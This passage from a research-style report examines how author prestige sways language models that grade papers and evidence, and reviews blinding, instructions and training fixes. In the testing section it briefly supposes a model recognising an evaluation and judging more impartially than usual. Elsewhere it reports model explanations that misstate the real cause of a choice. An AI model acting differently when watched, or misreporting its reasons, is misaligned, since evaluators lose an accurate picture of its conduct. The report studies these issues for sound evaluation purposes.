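Technical detail can also make weak evidence look strong. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source described a plausible method and reported either valid or impossible statistics. In the customer example, the impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400.

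The models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when they reviewed that claim alone, but they often gave the claim credit when they had to weigh it against the other sources. Across three topics, when no other source agreed with the claim, adding impossible statistics to the description of the method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

A model could label the version with strong evidence "established" because it contains more statistics, without judging whether they make sense. To check this, the tester can add a version that describes weak evidence in as much technical detail as the strong evidence. The extra detail shouldn't move the label closer to "established".

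How much a model responds to evidence also depends on which feature of the evidence changes. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios that varied a source's track record, the quality of its current evidence and whether reports came from independent observations. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 70 percentage points when the reports were independent rather than copies of one observation, but by 9 points when the evidence identified its subject fully rather than partly. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by less than 5 points in either case.

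GPT-6 Sol did respond to the sources' track records. When two sources disagreed, it always sided with the one that had been right in seven of eight earlier reports over the one that had been right in four. When the reports were arranged differently, independence also shifted its choices by 42 points. A tester who changed only one feature of the evidence in one format might wrongly conclude that a model ignores evidence. Track record is real evidence about a source, so these results don't show how the models would respond to prestige.

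### Measuring noise

The tester should also run some versions twice without changing them and tabulate the label changes in the same way. If 9 labels rise and 8 fall between these identical runs, 17 changes are normal, and only an imbalance between rises and falls suggests an effect.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured how much scores varied when a model reviewed the same paper ten times. The standard deviation ranged from 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 to 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Noise of this size can look like bias if a tester counts only changed decisions. When the researchers compared papers rewritten in native and non-native English, Gemini accepted one version and rejected the other for 22% of papers, but it favoured each style in half of these cases.

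Testers can also check that the test detects a bias when one is deliberately introduced. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the model reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style and repeated the comparison on 126 papers. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, up from 1.2 times. Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 still showed no significant preference. They may have ignored the instruction, or the test may not be sensitive enough for them, so their original null results are less informative. For prestige, the tester could instruct a model to favour famous universities and check that the measured source sensitivity rises.

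Testing many models, fields and names also produces false alarms. Zhang and colleagues planned 48 main comparisons for a follow-up experiment. At the 5% level, about two or three would look significant even if nothing had an effect. The researchers used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 48, the next with 0.05 ÷ 47 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. A less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results.

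### Choosing names and claims

As in tests of paper scores, the tester should add a blinded condition and an ordinary researcher's name as baselines.

Real universities have associations besides prestige, such as their country, while invented ones like Alharbi's may partly measure the effect of unfamiliarity. Using both would show whether the result depends on which kind is used.

The attribution must also be believable, because the effect of a mismatch between author and subject, like those Guan tested, can be mistaken for an effect of prestige. Both named authors should be equally likely to have run the study.

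A model may also remember from its training how well established a claim is. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) asked models to guess the IPCC's confidence in statements from its reports. The models distinguished the confidence levels about twice as well for a report published before the training cutoff of GPT-3.5, one of the models tested, as for two published later. This gap suggests that the models were partly remembering the answers, though part of it may be due to the reports covering different subjects.

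Using only new findings would avoid this, but a finding published after a model's training ended has rarely had time to become established. The tester can instead invent both the findings and the replications, much as Schuster and colleagues used fictional facts. Schuster and colleagues also controlled for models' tendency to favour an answer because of its position or the word used for it. For evidence labels, this means varying the order in which the prompt lists "established", "contested" and "speculative".

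Claims that always receive the same label can't reveal an effect. Guan planned to keep only claims that two of the models rated between 20 and 80 out of 100 before anyone endorsed them. A tester can use a pilot to find claims whose labels vary, but should then collect new labels for the main test, because reusing the pilot labels would introduce regression to the mean.

A model may also treat an invented study with a famous author as a test, and it might then judge more impartially than usual. The tester should search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested or about fake authors. Deleting only the runs with such remarks could bias the comparison if famous names prompt more of them than unknown names do. It is safer to drop a claim from all four conditions if any version prompts such a remark, and to report the results with and without those claims. The search could still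 miss runs where the model treats the prompt as a test without mentioning it.

### Removing the evidence and asking for reasons

A claim-only condition gives the model the claim and its author but no evidence, to measure how much of the label comes from what the model learned in training. If the model already labels most claims "established" in this condition, a high share of "established" labels in the strong-evidence version doesn't show that it used the studies.

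The claim-only condition also helps explain why an author's name affects the label. If a famous author raises the share of "established" labels by 40 percentage points when the model sees no evidence, but by only 5 points when it sees a detailed summary, the model is mostly using reputation in place of missing evidence.

The tester can also ask the model to explain its labels, but in separate runs, because writing reasons may change the label. Suppose that only 10 of the 56 explanations (18%) for labels that rose under the famous name mention the author. The tester should compare this rate with the rate for labels that stayed the same, since mentioning the author doesn't prove that the name affected the label.

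A model may also question a claim and still endorse its source. In Pradhan and Goley's customer example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning questioned the impossible statistics 29% of the time, but about half of those responses still endorsed the source. One called the narrow interval suspicious, then gave the source's analysis significant weight. Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning questioned the statistics 15% of the time, and 65% of those responses still endorsed the source.

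Zhang and colleagues used separate requests to test whether a model can recognize the more reliable source and whether the source influences its choices. Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the two records did not change its choices. Asking a model which source is more reliable therefore can't replace measuring whether its choices change when the source does.

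### Existing collections of graded claims

Several datasets already grade claims by the strength of their evidence, but none is ready for this test. ClimateX has 8,094 statements from three IPCC reports, with confidence ratings from low to very high. It doesn't include the underlying studies, and its single rating per statement doesn't show which statements are contested. The reports are also old enough that current models could have seen them in training.

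*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) uses a larger collection of 45,134 clinical claims, of which 20,611 have an evidence grade from very low to high. When 22 open models were asked to grade the claims directly, those that gave usable answers were right about 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among four options. But the models saw only the claims, and about 96% of the grades came from a database that ranked individual trials by quality. A model often can't tell how well a trial was run from one sentence about its result.

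The "high" grade also can't stand in for "established". Of the 513 claims graded "high", 396 describe medical practices that later trials overturned, because the dataset records how strong the evidence seemed before those trials. The grades are also closely tied to the claims' sources and writing style, so a model could appear sensitive to evidence by responding to style. Only the 122 recommendations from the US Preventive Services Task Force cover all four grades in one style.

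The most promising material is MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions about medical treatments from *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025). The questions are drawn from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses healthcare research, and come with the abstracts or full texts of the studies behind each conclusion. The dataset also includes the reviewers' rating of the certainty of the evidence, where they gave one, and an estimate of the share of studies that individually support the review's conclusion. That estimate could help to separate contested claims from those with little evidence.

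Polzak and colleagues found that all 24 models they tested were not sceptical enough of low-quality findings. The models were less accurate when the evidence was less certain, so the dataset includes cases where a famous name might have a large effect. A tester could remove the real authors from the studies, attribute the studies to famous or unknown researchers, and ask for an evidence label. But the reviews date from 2014 to 2024 and the models may have seen them in training, so the tester would need the claim-only condition to check what the models remember. With at most 284 claims, the test could detect a source effect as large as the one in the worked example, but probably not one of two points.

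## What reduces the influence of prestige?

Removing the author's name before a model reads the paper is the most dependable remedy, although recent models can often work out who wrote it. Telling a model to ignore prestige helps less, and a mild version of that instruction may increase the influence of prestige.

### Removing the names

Software can delete names and affiliations from a file before a model receives it, so that they can't affect the model's judgment. It can also delete other passages that identify the authors. Alharbi removed the acknowledgments, which may thank a university, and the reference lists, which may reveal whose earlier work a paper builds on. He also cropped page headers that named the conference.

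Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding, partly because an editor can verify it by inspecting the exact text sent to a model, whereas nobody can be sure what a human reviewer already knows about a paper. They also recommend blinding any background material that the software adds to the prompt.

Editors who remove author names from some submissions should remove them from all. GPT-4o-mini rejected papers slightly more often when they listed no author, so blinding only some submissions could put those at a disadvantage.

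### How models identify authors anyway

Blinding can fail because the model remembers the paper, as GPT-4o-mini did with six of Howell's ten articles until the researchers reworded them.

Newer models can also identify who wrote papers they have never seen. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 papers about language technology posted online in October 2026. The models had no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author for 46% of the papers that an AI-text detector had not labelled as AI-written.

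To see what gave the authors away, the researchers varied how much Claude Opus 5.5 saw of 34 of these papers.

| What Claude Opus 5.5 received | Papers for which it named an author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords about the topic | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full main text | 76% |

For the keywords and abstracts, the prompt asked for two researchers who work on the problem rather than the paper's author. With so few papers, each percentage could be off by 10 to 17 points. Even so, the title and abstract seem to reveal an author of roughly half the papers, and a reviewer can hardly judge a paper without them.

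The usual precautions only partly help. Across all 120 papers, Opus 5.5 named an author of 61% of those that cited the authors' own work and 30% of those that didn't. When another model rewrote the papers to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's overall success rate fell only from 35% to 31%. Rewriting may also affect the verdict, since *Style over Substance?* cites recent evidence that paraphrasing a paper can substantially change the score a model gives it.

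Blinding may hide the identities of unknown authors better than those of well-known ones. In a separate test on anonymous conference reviews, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and of none by people it rated as unfamiliar. If papers follow the same pattern, a well-known author could still benefit from their name after the conference removes it. Familiarity is not the same as eminence, though, and a reviewer's citation count had a correlation of only 0.11 with how often the model identified them.

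Seniority made little difference in an easier task, picking a paper's author from a list. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B a title, an abstract and five possible authors from the same field. The model ranked the correct author first 42% of the time. Its shortlist of about two names included the correct author 54% of the time when that person was the paper's most published author, and 52% when they were the least published. Because the prompt supplied the names, the model did not have to recall obscure researchers.

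Twenty human researchers given the same task were right 11% of the time, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. This result is therefore hard to interpret and probably exaggerates the model's advantage.

Neither study tested whether recognising an author changes a model's verdict. A model might name the author when asked but not use that knowledge when scoring the paper. A tester could check this by restoring the real names to blinded papers by famous authors. If the model was already using the identities it recognised, restoring the names should raise scores less for papers whose authors it had identified than for papers whose authors it hadn't.

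A conference can also check its blinding by asking the model, in a separate session, who wrote each paper. It can then compare the answers with the real author lists to see which papers the model can attribute correctly.

### Leaks from outside the paper

A model that can search the web may find a copy of an anonymised paper that names its authors. Zhao and colleagues report that 38% of the ICLR 2026 submissions that received a decision had a preprint online before reviewing began. In one version of King and Worthington's experiment, the AI reviewer averaged 12.4 searches per review. Some of the anonymised drafts dated from as early as 2019, so the reviewer may have found published versions with the authors' names.

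Turning off search keeps the model from finding author names online but makes it harder for the model to judge whether a finding is new. Software could instead delete author names from the search results before the model reads them.

The user's account can also reveal an author's name to the model. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, quoted the account holder's email address when identifying that person as a text's author. To avoid this, they ran most of their tests through a direct connection to the models. King and Worthington's proposal that authors generate the official AI review of their own papers could have the same problem, since an author's account might reveal their name even if the file contained no names.

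### Telling a model to ignore prestige

The most direct test of such instructions is *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave eight models 250 research questions, each with ten papers, and asked which paper best addressed each question. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, publication venue and citation count, as well as its authors' affiliations and h-indices (a measure based on publications and citations). The researchers then swapped the venue, citation and author details between high-prestige and low-prestige papers and counted how often a model's choice changed.

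They repeated the test with a mild and a strong instruction. The mild one told models not to consider fame, institutional prestige, h-indices or citation counts. The strong one told them to ignore every sign of prestige, including where the paper was published, and to judge only the abstract.

| Instruction | Choices that changed after the swap | Explanations that mentioned authority |
|---|---|---|
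| None | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction reduced the number of changed choices in all eight models. The mild instruction had little overall effect, which could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

The strong instruction may have worked better because it mentioned the place of publication, which the mild instruction left out. In a pilot with three small models, that detail influenced the choice most. Adding it to the mild instruction would show whether the extra emphasis matters.

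The mild instruction appeared to backfire for three commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their rate of changed choices rose by 3.9 percentage points on average (p = 0.02), though the increase was not significant for any single model. The models may have relied more on the place of publication once the prompt ruled out the other signals, but the experiment did not test this.

The table probably overstates how much prestige influence remains under the strong instruction. Jinadu and colleagues count every changed choice as bias, but they ran the models at default settings, which allow some randomness. Some choices would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

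Another of their tests gives a rough upper limit for this noise. When they inflated the prestige of mid-ranking papers instead of swapping details, 21.8% of choices changed with no instruction and 21.0% with the strong one. Noise alone should not change more choices than that. Subtracting these figures from the results of the swap gives:

no instruction: 44.2 − 21.8 = 22.4 points

strong instruction: 31.4 − 21.0 = 10.4 points

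The strong instruction removed about 54% of the effect of the swap if all the changes in the inflation test were noise, and 29% if none were. In the second case, it removed almost none of the effect of inflated prestige. Running identical prompts twice would narrow this range.

The models' explanations are a poor guide to whether the instruction worked. Under the strong instruction, mentions of authority in the explanations fell by about three quarters, more than even the most favourable estimate of the drop in prestige's influence on the models' choices.

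Choosing a paper to read also differs from judging whether its claim is true, so the same instruction might work better or worse for evidence labels. When models score papers, listing the criteria does not seem to reduce the influence of reputation. One of Zhao and colleagues' prompts named six criteria, including soundness and the extent of the experiments, but reputation raised scores as much as it did with a prompt that mainly described the conference. None of their prompts told the model to ignore the author.

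Howell and colleagues expect blinding to be more reliable than instructions. They cite studies of race and hiring in which fairness instructions produced superficial or unstable improvements.

### Telling a model to check the evidence

Another approach is to point the model to the evidence. Alharbi added an instruction to check the numbers in the abstract against the results, and descriptions of figures against the figures. The share of planted errors that the models found rose from 12.1% to 22.2%, so they still missed most of them. The rate improved for both models, with and without figures.

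This shows that the instruction increases scrutiny, but not that it reduces the influence of prestige. The models had already found about as many errors under prestigious affiliations as under others, so there was no measurable prestige effect to reduce.

More checking might still help indirectly, since a model that finds more flaws can rely less on the author's name to estimate a paper's quality. But the model might also find a flaw and penalize it less because the author is famous. A tester could measure this by comparing how much the same detected error lowers the score under a famous name and an unknown one, with and without the instruction.

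### Showing the source second

A two-step procedure would let a model use relevant facts about the source without letting the name shape its first judgment.

1. The model reads the claim and evidence without names and gives an evidence label.
2. Software saves this label so that the model can't revise it.
3. The model then sees the source and may propose a different label.
4. To change the label, it must give a specific reason, such as a retraction or a replication by the original team. "The author is highly respected" would not count.
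5. A person who doesn't know the author's identity decides whether the reason justifies the change.

Because the procedure records both labels, a tester can count how often famous names raise a label and unknown names lower it.

Howell, Jinadu, Zhao and their colleagues did not test this procedure, and related experiments suggest it has two weaknesses. Tang and Lin found that models were more likely to abandon an answer they had already given when a supposed expert disagreed, so committing to a label first may not be enough. The reason a model gives for changing its answer may also differ from the real cause. For example, the model that Joswin and colleagues tested chose a physician's answer even though it contradicted the model's own written reasoning.

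Repeating the second step with different names would help expose both problems, because the final label should not change if the new facts stay the same.

### Averaging over several bylines

A tester can also show the same paper to a model under several bylines and average the scores. If every paper gets the same set of invented bylines, the real author's reputation can affect the average only if the model recognises who wrote the paper.

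Averaging scores takes several runs per paper and achieves much the same as blinding. It could be useful for a model that behaves oddly when no author is shown, but the average may not match the blinded score. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared scores for unlabelled texts with scores for texts credited to either the judging model or another source. The last column here is calculated from its results.

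| Model | Change when credited to itself | Change when credited to another source | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | +0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | +0.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | −0.29 |

The two labels shift Gemini's score by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions, so averaging the two labelled scores would nearly remove the effect. Both labels lower Llama's score, so its average would still be well below its unlabelled score. Averaging scores across famous and obscure authors could leave a similar bias.

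If the average shifts every paper's score by the same amount, an editor can move the acceptance threshold to match. A shift that differs between papers would change their ranking. Popov's experiment with filenames suggests that the effect of a name varies from text to text.

Evidence labels can't be averaged like scores, but disagreement between them is useful. If a model calls a claim "established" when it is attributed to each of three famous authors and "speculative" when it is attributed to each of three unknown ones, the user should see that split instead of a single label.

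### Training for consistent verdicts

Developers could also train a model to give the same verdict whoever the author is. During training, the model would judge each paper under two sources, and the training process would penalise both wrong verdicts and differences between the pair:

total penalty = error in the verdicts + λ × difference between the verdicts

The number λ sets how much consistency matters compared with accuracy. Without the first term, a model could avoid any penalty by giving every paper a 7. Its source sensitivity would be zero, but its evidence sensitivity would also be zero.

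The training would need papers or claims with reliable verdicts. If those verdicts came from reviewers who could see the authors' names, the model might learn the reviewers' bias along with their judgment. The training should also include cases where facts about the source ought to change the verdict. Otherwise, the model might learn to ignore retraction notices as well as Harvard affiliations.

Howell and colleagues call for tests of enforced blinding and of changes to a model's internal representations, rather than relying on prompts. Liao and Cao used the second approach when they adjusted a model's activations, which narrowed the gap between trusted and distrusted news outlets. But they did not retrain the model or test it on research papers.

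### What blinding hides

Removing all information about the source can hide facts that matter to an evidence label, such as whether a drug's manufacturer employs the authors or whether an apparent replication came from the original team. It also prevents the model from looking up whether a journal has retracted the study.

The last of these can make a large difference. In the earlier example, a successful independent replication raised a claim's probability from 91% to over 99%. But suppose the original team ran the second study with the same faulty software. The study would still have a 90% chance of success if the claim were true, but a 60% chance if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5, so a success raises the probability to just 94%. A blinded model could treat this study as an independent replication and wrongly label the claim "established".

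An editor can avoid much of this problem by removing only the names and keeping the relevant facts. The model might receive a note that studies 1 and 3 share two authors, that the company selling the drug paid for study 2, and that a journal has retracted study 4. Someone with access to the names would have to write these notes and use the same wording for famous and unknown authors.

Editors can treat references the same way. Deleting the whole list, as Alharbi did, prevents the model from checking whether the paper describes earlier work fairly. Hiding only the authors' own papers would preserve most of the list, though the gaps might hint at who the authors are.

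It is hard to give a model an author's record in the same field without also conveying prestige, because describing past successes also conveys reputation. Omitting the record probably loses little, since it seems to add little once the evidence is visible.

### Conference and journal rules

ICLR and AAAI require anonymous submissions, so an AI system that reads only the submitted file should not see the authors' names, though one that searches the web might find a signed preprint. A conference could extend AAAI's rule against trying to identify authors to cover its software by blocking searches for a paper's title and logging the pages the system opens.

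The Harvard service that King and Worthington studied removes authors' identities from every manuscript before review. At a journal with single-blind review, the reviewer's copy includes the authors' names. A reviewer who uploads that copy to a chatbot therefore reveals the names to it, unless the journal supplies a blinded version to upload instead.

In November 2025, a fault in OpenReview, a website that many conferences use to manage submissions, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers at ICLR and several other conferences. Zhao and colleagues report that this prompted some researchers to call for an end to anonymity and a move to fully open review. Even if conferences did so, they could still remove authors' names from the copy of a paper they give to a model.
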